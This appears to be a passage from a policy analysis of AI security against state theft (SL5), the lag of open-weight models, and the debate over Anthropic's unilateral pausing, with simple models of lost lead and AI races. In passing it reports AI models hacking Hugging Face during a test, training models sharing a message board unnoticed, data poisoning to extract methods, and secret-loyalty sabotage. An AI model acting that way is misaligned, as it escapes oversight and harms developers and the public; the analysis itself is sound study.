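Rivals can also learn how a developer builds its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's work on weights, examines how a developer might protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new network design, a better way to select training data, or a trick for running a finished model faster.

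Such ideas are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that missed a year of improvements would need almost three times as much computing power to train an equally good model. If it learned them from a competitor, it could make up for a large shortage of chips.

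Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors for insights, in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier list for weights, and six are new. Three of the new ones are surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. In the fourth and fifth, a former employee may take ideas to a new job, and a skilled questioner may draw them out of a current employee. In the sixth, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model later reveals its developer's methods.

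An idea is harder to guard than a file, partly because it may be short enough for one person to remember. The main idea behind the transformer, the network design used in nearly all large language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Limits on outgoing data can't stop a leak of a few sentences.

Ideas also exist in many places at once. A developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a training method may appear in code, design documents, chat messages and slides, and in the memories of everyone who has worked on it. Engineers have to know a method to apply it. Outsiders can sometimes infer it from a model's behavior, as happened with models that reason step by step before they answer. An AI coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may also show employees things they don't have permission to see.

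The study draws on 20 experts through a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. They were most worried about spying through people, including employees who accidentally give away secrets at conferences or parties. They also judged that amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. These are judgments about what attackers could do, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure how much has leaked or how much any particular leak would matter.

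Anthropic's handling of the METR investigation suggests that it takes the danger seriously. It told METR that its redactions aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it apparently thought that even a written summary of its research could help a competitor.

The RAND team proposes five security levels for insights, each added to suitable protection for weights. At the highest level, staff could not work on protected insights from home, and the developer would restrict their travel and might house them on site. Nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive areas, which would be especially awkward for AI researchers because they often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a sharper conflict with productivity than for weights, because the restrictions would affect daily conversations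 and documents as well as access to a few machines.

A developer could reasonably choose strong security for weights and much weaker security for ideas. A thief can use stolen weights immediately. A good training method would be useful for successive generations of models, but the thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers to apply it, and other researchers may soon discover it anyway. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, and others for years.

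This distinction becomes less clear for a model that can do research. Someone who stole such a model could use it to produce new ideas, if they had the chips to test them. Protecting the model's weights would therefore also protect some of the developer's future methods, though not the ones its staff already know.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Even a developer that lost no weights would face competition from models that anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far these models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to score as high on an index that combines many tests. The lag is the number of days between the two releases.

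Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models trailed by about two to six months at release, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

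Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two recent models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

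The Chinese models may owe part of their progress to distillation, so these figures do not show how fast rivals would catch up on their own. Anthropic has argued that the US and its allies could perhaps "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by stopping distillation and the evasion of chip export controls. This estimate is a forecast, and the company would benefit commercially from both policies. But if it is even roughly right, distillation and export control evasion account for most of the difference between the present gap and a lead of a year or more.

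The figures also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the real gap is seven months.

### How much of a lead can weight security preserve?

Stronger security for a model already on sale would probably protect a lead of a few months. If a state had stolen Claude Fable 5.1 on its release day, it would have had that level of general ability about two months before a free, downloadable model matched it. In cybersecurity, the lead might have been half a year. A rival can match a model's test scores without matching everything it can do, so the benefit of keeping the weights safe may be somewhat larger. A few months could matter a great deal if the model helps people attack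 computer networks, but they would not give a developer enough time for a long pause.

Weight security can preserve much more of a lead when it protects an unreleased model that greatly speeds up research. Nobody outside the developer can distill the model, no free substitute exists, and the developer may be using it to move further ahead every week. The protection matters most against a state that has plenty of chips but worse models, since it could immediately use the stolen model for research. A state short of chips would gain less from the theft and would also catch up more slowly on its own.

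The developer would have to protect its most important methods as well as the model's weights. Otherwise a rival with enough chips could train a similar model without stealing the weights. A state attacker must also be unable to steal something nearly as good from a less secure company. And the protection has to be in place before the model exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full self-improvement by AI less than a year away. The SL5 Task Force is aiming to have the protection ready in 2028 or 2029.

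## Why might a safety-focused developer decline to adopt it alone?

If a model that greatly speeds up AI research arrives before SL5 is ready, a developer that insists on SL5 for it will have to pause. The main argument against adopting SL5 alone is that rivals would keep going, leaving the world in more danger than if the developer had continued with weaker security.

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest version of this argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), an essay defending Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its frontier safety policy. He led the rewrite, but the essay gives his own views, not the company's. The published policy sets out which safeguards Anthropic's models need at each level of capability. The old version implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time, and people generally took the requirements for very capable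 models to include security against state-backed thieves. The new version dropped the implied promise to pause.

He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral party. In his 2023 essay *We're not ready*, he disclosed that the marriage gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also helped invent this kind of policy in 2023, so the newer essay partly criticizes his own earlier work.

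Karnofsky writes about pausing in general, and SL5 is one of several requirements that could force a pause. Applied to SL5, his argument goes roughly like this:

1. A developer that insisted on state-proof security soon would have to halt most of its work on new models, perhaps for years.
2. Its rivals would go on developing theirs.
3. The least careful of them would then set the pace.
4. The careful developer would lose income, staff, influence, and frontier models to use in safety research.
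5. Its sacrifice would not persuade others to slow down.
6. Acting alone would therefore raise the total risk.

Nobody has a working SL5 system. Every other reason on the list is a forecast or depends on one, and some of the forecasts have much better support than others.

### Halting or slowing down

In early 2026, Anthropic's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw only two ways to have state-proof security by then. The company could pause development, potentially for years, or put security so far above everything else that the effect would be similar, for example by offering its models only in very limited settings. Anthropic (2026) put this more cautiously when it announced the new policy, writing that the strictest safeguards might be impossible without collective action and citing RAND's statement about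 SL5.

Some of Karnofsky's harshest critics accept this premise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment on the essay that he had repeatedly told Anthropic employees they could not expect to withstand state-backed hackers, and that nearly all of them had dismissed the warning.

But the premise applies to a developer that hasn't prepared. *What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) warned that developers were not on track to have such security when they needed it, so that one of them would "either proceed unsafely or pause while the less scrupulous race ahead". It recommended starting the slow work immediately. If the SL5 Task Force's design works, researchers at a developer that had done this would lose some speed but would not have to stop. The premise may therefore be weak for a developer that decides in 2029 after years of preparation, though it is strong for one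 that decides today.

Karnofsky thinks a binding promise makes a company prepare sooner only if people believe they can keep it. Anthropic's old policy pushed staff across the company to build filters that are hard to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, because everyone knew the leadership had publicly set this goal. But the urgency disappeared for the higher levels, where staff could either try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline was far away. Karnofsky compares this to running five kilometers, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

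He also thinks that the unreachable targets distorted the company's view of its own models. The old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Doing so would have been extremely costly and, in Karnofsky's opinion, of little benefit to the public. People at the company therefore had a strong incentive to conclude that the model was below the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic judged unreasonably, but he writes, "I have felt the pressure and wish we weren't in that world".

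One commenter replied that this should cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself. The commenter added that the company had relieved the pressure by removing the consequences of an alarming finding. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance anyone feels to admit a mistake, and that this was not a failure of governance.

This argument is only partly convincing. If a burdensome rule biases the people who apply it, a company can have someone else apply the rule instead of dropping it. Outside reviewers with full access would have much less at stake in the outcome. Anthropic has been trying out external review, but its policy requires such review only at a very high level of capability.

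### Who would set the pace

The forecast that rivals would carry on is probably the best supported. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky said he thought other companies would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to work at the frontier. He expected AI progress to slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the field. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *Time* a similar reason for dropping unilateral commitments, saying they made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

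OpenAI has given little sign that it would follow Anthropic's lead. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The day before, OpenAI had argued in a report that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Some evidence points the other way. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said something like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, suggested that company leaders might be more worried in private than they admit. Karnofsky would be very surprised if this were true of Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or the people building AI in China.

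One or two strong rivals would be enough to make the premise true. The LessWrong post proposes a three-month pause. According to the post, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies would be less inclined to join, but could not catch up much in that time. The margin would be thin, because three months is about the lag that Raschka measured in December for the best open-weight model, which is Chinese.

It is less clear that the least careful developer would take the lead. If Anthropic stopped, the new leader would be the next fastest company, perhaps OpenAI or Google, and both have safety policies broadly similar to Anthropic's. If the new leader were only slightly less careful than Anthropic, the change would add little danger.

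Another problem is that every developer can make this argument. Google could make it about OpenAI, OpenAI about Meta, and any American company about a Chinese one. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay objected that caution is not a fixed trait of a company, and that a cautious developer no longer deserves to be called cautious if it drops its own rules and moves as fast as it can to keep up with an incautious one.

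Karnofsky thinks careless companies gain little from the argument, because a company that made a safety commitment only to look good would drop it as soon as it became expensive, whatever Anthropic did. Williams and Freund (2026) are more concerned. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published on the blog of GovAI, a research organization, they count 11 other companies with similar policies, many modeled on Anthropic's. They worry that some of these companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse for their own. A company that cares somewhat about safety, and a lot about not looking worse than the leader, could well be influenced by Anthropic's example.

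Since a careless developer can make the same argument, outsiders have to judge a company by its conduct. Karnofsky recommends looking at its whole record rather than any single promise. He suggests that people who can't do that not trust any AI company.

### What the developer would lose

A developer that moved all its strong models onto an isolated network would lose most of its sales. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay guessed that Anthropic would lose 99 percent of its income. The company could keep selling older models under weaker security, which would reduce the loss until rivals' models were clearly better.

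The effect on staff is hard to predict. People who want to build the best models would presumably leave. But Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many of Anthropic's best people are there because the company makes an extra effort on safety, and some of them might be more loyal to a company that had stopped for the sake of safety.

Karnofsky seems most concerned that the developer would no longer be able to do what only a leading company can. Such a company can develop safety measures and make them cheap enough for rivals to copy. It can attract staff with its safety record, which puts pressure on other companies to improve theirs. Because it has the most capable models, it can also tell the world how they behave. Anthropic says some other companies have introduced filters similar to its own, which are meant to block help with biological weapons.

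A developer that stopped could continue its safety research on its last model and any open-weight model. But that research would become less relevant as rivals built models that the developer couldn't examine as deeply.

A developer that fell behind because of strict security would also lose influence when it most wanted others to listen. Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw. If a company in fifth place asks everyone to stop, the others can assume it's trying to avoid losing. A leader making the same request is giving up a likely win, so others have more reason to believe it is worried.

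Still, the leading developer has to propose a mutual pause at some point. In February, a critic complained that Anthropic had not even signed a statement saying it would pause if everyone else did. Anthropic's June post partly addressed this complaint. Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the problem requires collective action, and conclude that the company's own reasoning commits it to pushing harder for regulation.

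*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* raises a related doubt about developers who plan to keep their lead and use it for safety work at the last minute. They would then have to accept a certain commercial loss to avoid a disaster that might not happen, and they might well talk themselves into continuing. Karnofsky described the same bias inside Anthropic, and it would probably be worse with more money at stake.

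The people who make the argument also stand to profit if others accept it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it published its June post. A Fudan University commentary treats Anthropic's public restrictions on how the US military may use its models as part of the company's brand. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay was astonished that people could write so much about the new policy without mentioning the financial conflicts of interest.

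Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that people would rightly not see him as neutral. His financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and people outside the company accept parts of it. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes the same point that a single lab would accomplish little by pausing. The conflict of interest matters more for claims that outsiders cannot check, so Karnofsky's forecasts on matters such as how officials would react to a pause deserve somewhat less weight.

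Anthropic has accepted commercial losses before. It refused to remove its restrictions on military use from a contract with the Defense Department, and in February 2026 the president directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. The LessWrong post argues that the dispute helped Anthropic more than it hurt, by making the company look trustworthy, and that a pause might also win over some investors. That seems optimistic, because a company that stops improving its models will soon have less to offer every customer, whereas one that loses a single customer can still sell the same model to others.

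### The grey zone

Karnofsky thinks a pause would not move others, mainly because of what he calls the "grey zone". At some point a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk from its models is low, but it may take much longer to find evidence that would convince most people that the risk is high. He expects Anthropic to spend a long time between these two points, and doubts that pausing then would achieve much.

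Anthropic has struggled to establish how much its models increase the risk from biological weapons. In May 2025 it turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer argue convincingly that this risk was low. It then supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but in February 2026 Karnofsky wrote that there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. These trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

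Karnofsky thinks that if a company halted its work on evidence like this, most people would see it as "crying wolf". The company would look deluded, and its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit.

There may be less uncertainty about theft than about other dangers. Anthropic admits that it can't reliably stop the most capable states from stealing its models, and reviewers have said much the same about OpenAI, though it is uncertain how much harm a state could do with a stolen model. A developer could therefore justify pausing over security more easily than pausing because its model might be plotting against people. It could also say exactly when it would resume.

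To one critic, the grey zone instead seemed like a reason for more caution, because if nobody can measure the risk well enough to agree on it, no company can know that its next model is safe. Karnofsky replied that stricter promises do not always make a company less reckless, and that the new policy puts Anthropic in a better position to reduce risk worldwide. They disagree partly because the critic is asking whether it is safe to continue, while Karnofsky is asking whether stopping would help.

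Other critics think Karnofsky treats political will too much as something outside Anthropic's control. Anthropic is one of the most influential companies in the industry, and what it says and does affects what politicians consider possible. The LessWrong post gives the example of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first withheld from the public because of its hacking abilities. Governments took notice, and in Germany, Claudia Plattner, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, called for a national AI safety institute.

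Commenters on the post replied that Mythos was a special case. The danger was specific and easy to understand, and Anthropic could address it before a wider release. A pause over a vaguer danger, followed by a restart without much progress, might not send the same signal. Banks with large security budgets had also told the US Treasury that Mythos was important, so officials didn't have to take Anthropic's word for it. A company also gives up far less by withholding one model for a while than by halting development. The episode shows that a company can influence governments by acting alone, at least when others can check its reasons.

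The grey zone may also have shrunk since February. One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that a pause would work better later, once researchers at more companies were worried. That summer, OpenAI's models hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and it emerged that models in training had shared a message board for months without the company noticing. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that these events made many people far more alarmed. Karnofsky's forecast of how others would react is now ten months old and may be too pessimistic, although alarm among people who follow AI safety doesn't mean that governments agree.

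Karnofsky himself observes that regulators find it much easier to require practices that AI developers already follow than practices no one has tried, which is a good argument for setting an example. In 2024, a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post made the same point about transparency, arguing that if one company shows that a measure works, the government will meet less resistance when it applies the measure to others. A leading developer that operated under SL5 and stayed competitive would show that doing both is possible.

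But Karnofsky also observes that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry down. A developer that adopted SL5 and nearly stopped making progress would give them a reason never to require it. Whether the example helps or hurts therefore depends on how much SL5 would slow the developer down, which nobody has measured. Setting no example has a downside too. Anthropic now recommends safeguards for the whole industry that it does not promise to adopt alone, and a commenter compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat.

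Another commenter thought Karnofsky had misunderstood the purpose of commitments, which is to influence what others do, even if carrying them out later would be a bad idea. For example, a country threatens nuclear retaliation to deter attacks, although retaliating after one would do no good. On this view, a believable promise to pause might have prevented some of the racing that now makes a pause look pointless.

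The comparison is imperfect because retaliation hurts the attacker, while Anthropic's rivals would be glad to see it stop if Karnofsky is right about them. In that case, a promise to stop could not deter them. The promise might have influenced governments or more cautious companies, but there is no way to know now.

### Models that others can steal

Even if all these forecasts are right, acting alone would not necessarily raise the total risk. A developer that stays at the frontier without SL5 keeps building models that a state might steal, and each stolen model could help the rivals the developer hopes to stay ahead of.

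Habryka says people have often told him that it was very important to beat China. When he answered that China would just steal the weights of any really powerful model, they replied that this couldn't be right because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. He believes some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known that state-proof security was out of reach without drastic action.

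Karnofsky himself made a similar point in the 80,000 Hours interview, saying that a developer whose weights someone can steal has little chance of slowing down if things get really scary. This is a problem for his argument, because being able to slow down at a critical moment is one of the main reasons for a careful developer to want a lead.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, made a broader objection in a June 2026 post that Willison (2026) quoted. Howard argued that a company with the best model pushes the frontier forward when it uses that model for its own AI research. If the leader wanted to slow AI development, he said, it could let everyone except itself use its best model for AI research. Howard does not want to slow AI down, and meant to show that Anthropic's behavior contradicts its stated concern. His proposal would at best slow development until another company took the lead, but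 a leader that keeps going does speed up the race.

Part of Karnofsky's defense is that weight theft may not be the most important security problem. He increasingly thinks it may matter more to stop people or AI systems from sabotaging a model, for example by training it to be secretly loyal to someone. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on weights led it to neglect ordinary security work that would protect against many threats. These are good reasons to spend a limited security budget differently, but they don't make it less harmful for a state to steal a model that can do AI research.

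Karnofsky's argument is strongest when the careful developer is only slightly ahead. A state would then gain little more by stealing its model than by stealing a rival's, and a long halt would soon put the rival in front. If the developer is far ahead with a model that speeds up research, theft would do much more damage, and the developer could lose some time and still be ahead.

### When stopping alone could be right

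Karnofsky writes that a unilateral pause could be a good idea under various circumstances that might plausibly arise, including as a way to sound the alarm. He has a private document about those circumstances, which he may turn into a public one. He objects to promising a pause because he has very little confidence that anyone can define the right conditions beforehand.

In the 80,000 Hours interview he was more specific, though he spoke only for himself. If he ran a company whose AI could cause unlimited harm, and he saw concrete signs that it wanted to, he would stop. If the AI might be able to take over the world and might want to, but nobody could tell, he would ask what a pause could accomplish. He would consult his policy staff and people who know the other companies to judge whether the world would take the warning seriously or laugh at it.

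Both of these cases are about the AI's own intentions. Karnofsky said that if a company had a strong enough case that its AI was not trying to take over and would do more good than harm, it would have no good reason to pause, however capable the AI was. A well-behaved model that a hostile state could steal would pass the first part of this test. Whether it passed the second part would depend on how the company counted the harm a thief might do with it.

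Karnofsky's critics mostly do not want Anthropic to pause just because it once said it would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that essentially nobody takes that view, although he thinks people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promises. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable", but he still thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and focus on campaigning for a general pause.

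Habryka and Karnofsky agree that AI is moving too fast and that no company can currently keep out a determined state. They disagree about whether the industry's most safety-minded company would have more influence if it stopped or if it stayed ahead. Karnofsky would leave that decision to the company's leaders when the time comes, who would face the same pressure he felt over the capability thresholds.

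## When does the lost lead outweigh the protection gained?

A developer can lose its lead through theft or because security measures slow its work. Both losses can be measured in months, so a simple model can compare them. All the model's numbers are assumptions, because no one has measured the slowdown and no thefts have been publicly confirmed.

### Counting the months

Suppose a developer is L months ahead of its only rival. It has T months of work left, at its normal speed, on a model that could do most AI research. If it adopts SL5 now, it loses a share s of its speed, so the remaining work takes T/(1 − s) months. The delay, D, is the extra time:

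D = T/(1 − s) − T = Ts/(1 − s)

Let p be the chance that someone steals the model without SL5, and q the chance with it. Assume for now that the thief is the rival, for example a company backed by a foreign state, that a theft wipes out the lead, and that the rival otherwise keeps its pace. The expected lead, meaning the average over many repetitions, is then (1 − p)L without SL5 and (1 − q)(L − D) with it. As long as D is smaller than L, SL5 gives the larger expected lead if

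D/L < (p − q)/(1 − q)

The left side is the share of the lead that the slowdown uses up. If SL5 is perfect, q is zero and the right side equals p. For a developer facing a 40 percent risk of theft, the lost lead would then outweigh the protection only if the slowdown used up more than 40 percent of the lead. If SL5 sometimes fails, that threshold is lower.

If a developer has a six-month lead and a year of work left, and SL5 cuts its pace by 20 percent, the work takes 15 months and the lead shrinks to three. With a 10 percent chance of theft under SL5, the expected lead is 2.7 months, assuming theft eliminates the lead. Without SL5, the expected lead is 2.4 months if the risk of theft is 60 percent and 3.6 months if it is 40 percent. SL5 therefore gives the larger expected lead only if the risk of theft without it is above 55 percent.

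A 40 percent slowdown delays the developer by eight months, so the rival finishes two months ahead. A slowdown of one third, as in the earlier example of a developer that does a fifth of its research directly on the weights, is enough to eliminate the six-month lead.

Six months is a mid-range estimate of the lead. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the other companies are three to nine months behind the leader. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to that scenario, puts China about six months behind. The leading American companies are probably closer to each other. Miles Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025) that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and that a security measure that slowed a company by 50 percent would be "simply untenable". In the model, a 50 percent slowdown doubles the time the remaining work takes. A developer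 two months ahead, with a year of work left, would lose its whole lead to a slowdown of one seventh.

The 10 percent chance of theft under SL5 may be too hopeful. Dean defines the highest level of weight security as a 95 percent chance of defeating a top-priority attempt to steal the weights in under two months. If a state could make a fresh, independent attempt every two months, it would have about a 32 percent chance of succeeding within the 15 months. The expected lead with SL5 would then be only two months, which is shorter than the expected lead without it, even if the risk of theft without it was 60 percent. Real attempts are not independent, since a defense that stops one will probably stop a similar one, so 32 percent is likely too high. But the chance of theft under SL5 still grows with time, and the slowdown gives the thief three more months to try.

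The assumption that theft wipes out the lead favors SL5. A thief without enough chips might close only half the gap. With a 60 percent risk of theft, the developer would then expect to keep 4.2 months of its lead without SL5 and 2.9 months with it, so SL5 would go from slightly better to clearly worse.

### Switching security on late

The delay depends on how much work remains, so a developer can reduce it by adopting SL5 later. If it adopts SL5 only for the last three months of work, a 20 percent slowdown delays it by about three weeks. At a 40 percent risk of theft, the expected lead is 4.7 months with SL5 and 3.6 without it. SL5 then gives a larger expected lead whenever the risk is above about 21 percent. Even with a 40 percent slowdown, the expected lead at a 40 percent risk would be the same with or without SL5.

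| Use of SL5 | Slowdown | Risk of theft without SL5 | Delay (months) | Expected lead without SL5 (months) | Expected lead with SL5 (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole year | 20% | 60% | 3 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Whole year | 20% | 40% | 3 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Last three months | 20% | 40% | 0.75 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| Whole year | 40% | 40% | 8 | 3.6 | None: the rival is ahead |

This result holds only if nobody has stolen the weights before the switch, so that the whole 40 percent risk falls in the last three months. If the risk were spread evenly over the year, the developer would have a 68 percent chance of reaching the switch without a theft. Its expected lead would drop to 3.2 months, or about 3.5 if the chance of theft under SL5 also falls because the weights are exposed for less time. Both figures are slightly below its expected lead without SL5.

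A developer that plans to wait before adopting the highest level of security (SL5) has to guess when someone will try to steal its model. A state might well hold back its best methods until a model is worth the trouble, which would favor waiting. But the model may be worth stealing before the developer thinks it is. In Dean's forecast, China steals the leading American company's weights in early 2027. The US government helps the company reach SL5 only after the theft, and getting there takes about another 12 months, so the company takes on the burden of SL5 after losing most of what it was meant to protect.

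Waiting also requires preparation. Even if the switch took only the six months the SL5 Task Force hopes for, the developer would have to decide about nine months before it expected to finish.

### When the thief can rob someone else

The closest rival to OpenAI or Anthropic is another American company, and the most capable thief is a foreign state that can choose which company to steal from.

Suppose the runner-up is g months behind the leader and easy to steal from. If the leader adopts SL5, a state can steal the runner-up's model instead and end up about g months behind the leader. Without SL5, the state could have stolen the leader's model and caught up. The leader's security therefore delays the state by at most g months, however good it is.

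Adopting the highest level of security alone may add very little protection. In a scenario from the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the leading American developer is about a month ahead of its competitors, and the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind until the Chinese government steals the leader's weights. If only the leader had been impossible to steal from, China could still have come within about a month of it by stealing a competitor's weights. The real gap could be even smaller. On November 26, *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic and OpenAI the same model score, 174. That score is for public models, though, and the gap between the companies' unreleased models may be larger.

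The delay from SL5 can also make theft more damaging. If the leader is one month ahead and SL5 delays it by three, the runner-up finishes two months before it. If the state then steals the runner-up's model, it is also two months ahead of the leader. Without SL5, theft could at most have brought the state level with the leader.

With more companies, a thief can steal from the most advanced one that is still easy to rob. If three companies are one, three and six months behind the leader, and all are easy to rob, SL5 at the leader alone puts the thief one month behind. If the second-place company also adopts it, the thief is three months behind, and if the third does too, six months. The first company to upgrade gains the least protection, although it takes the same risk of falling behind as the others.

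Open-weight models impose a similar limit even if a state steals nothing, because it can always download one that is about three months behind the public closed models. But for an unreleased model far ahead of everyone else's, g is large, and one company's security could delay a state by most of a year.

If every developer slows down equally, the leader's lead gets longer instead of shorter. A rival that would need six months to catch up at its normal speed needs 7.5 months at 80 percent of that speed. A lead of L months becomes L/(1 − s) months when everyone slows by a fraction s. A 40 percent slowdown would therefore lengthen a six-month lead to ten months if everyone shared it, but would put a lone adopter two months behind.

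The extra months are worth less than they seem if safety research also slows by 20 percent, because the developer can then do only six months' worth of it in 7.5 months. A shared slowdown mainly keeps the developer from losing three months of its lead. People whose work SL5 doesn't slow, such as legislators, would get the full benefit of the extra time. These gains depend on the foreign rival slowing down too. If it doesn't, the American companies' lead over it shrinks just as a lone adopter's would.

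### *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), presents an early and influential formal model of AI races. It deals with safety precautions in general, which resemble SL5 in that they slow a team down.

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with precautions of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of disaster. When µ is large, ability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

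A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If a team cuts its precautions slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/µ, and the more it hates losing, the more it values that gain. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n with n teams. The two effects balance when precautions equal µ/(en), up to the maximum of 1. With more teams, each one expects to win less often, so the danger from its own AI affects its decision less.

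Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No one's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own ability. The weak ones then take the risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. With µ at 6 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

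The three researchers were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model. At high enmity, teams are most dangerous when they know everything about each other, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. This might seem to favor SL5, which would make it harder for rivals to learn how advanced a developer's models are.

Later models don't support such a general conclusion. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that races are less risky when everyone's ability is public than when it is private, except where a small advantage nearly decides the winner. When abilities are public, states may learn that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), hidden progress makes mutual restraint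 harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds.

*Racing to the Precipice* leaves out theft, its most important omission for a decision about SL5. In its model, a losing team can't copy the winner's AI, and a lead is safe until the race ends. Theft can be added to the version in which everyone knows everyone's ability. There the leader's precautions equal its lead divided by the enmity, again up to 1. If a theft made the runner-up equal to the leader, the lead and the leader's precautions would both fall to zero. SL5 would protect the lead from theft but also reduce it. The average level of precautions therefore rises and falls with the expected lead, as in the count of months, until the lead is so large that the leader already takes every precaution.

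Even with that addition, the precautions in the 2013 model differ from SL5 because they protect everyone if the careful team wins. SL5 at the winning company does little against a state that can steal from the company in second place.

Fudenberg and Koh call the 2013 model static because each team makes one choice and keeps to it. In their own model, two firms can change speed at any moment, and a leader can race ahead and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. It can pause only while it has a lead, so theft would matter a great deal in such a race, but Fudenberg and Koh don't model theft either.

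### What a count of months leaves out

The right choice depends on how long the safety work takes, not just on the average lead. With a 40 percent risk of theft, SL5 for the whole year gives a 90 percent chance of a three-month lead, or 2.7 months on average. Going without SL5 gives a 60 percent chance of a six-month lead, or 3.6 months on average. If the developer needs two months to find out why its model deceives people, SL5 is clearly better, because it gives a 90 percent chance of having enough time instead of 60 percent. If the developer needs four months, SL5 gives it no chance of having enough time, while going without still gives it 60 percent. The developer may not know how long it needs until the work has started.

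Counting months also ignores whether the developer uses its lead for safety, and it treats every month as equally useful. A month near the end, when the developer can study the finished model, is probably more useful for safety than a month a year earlier.

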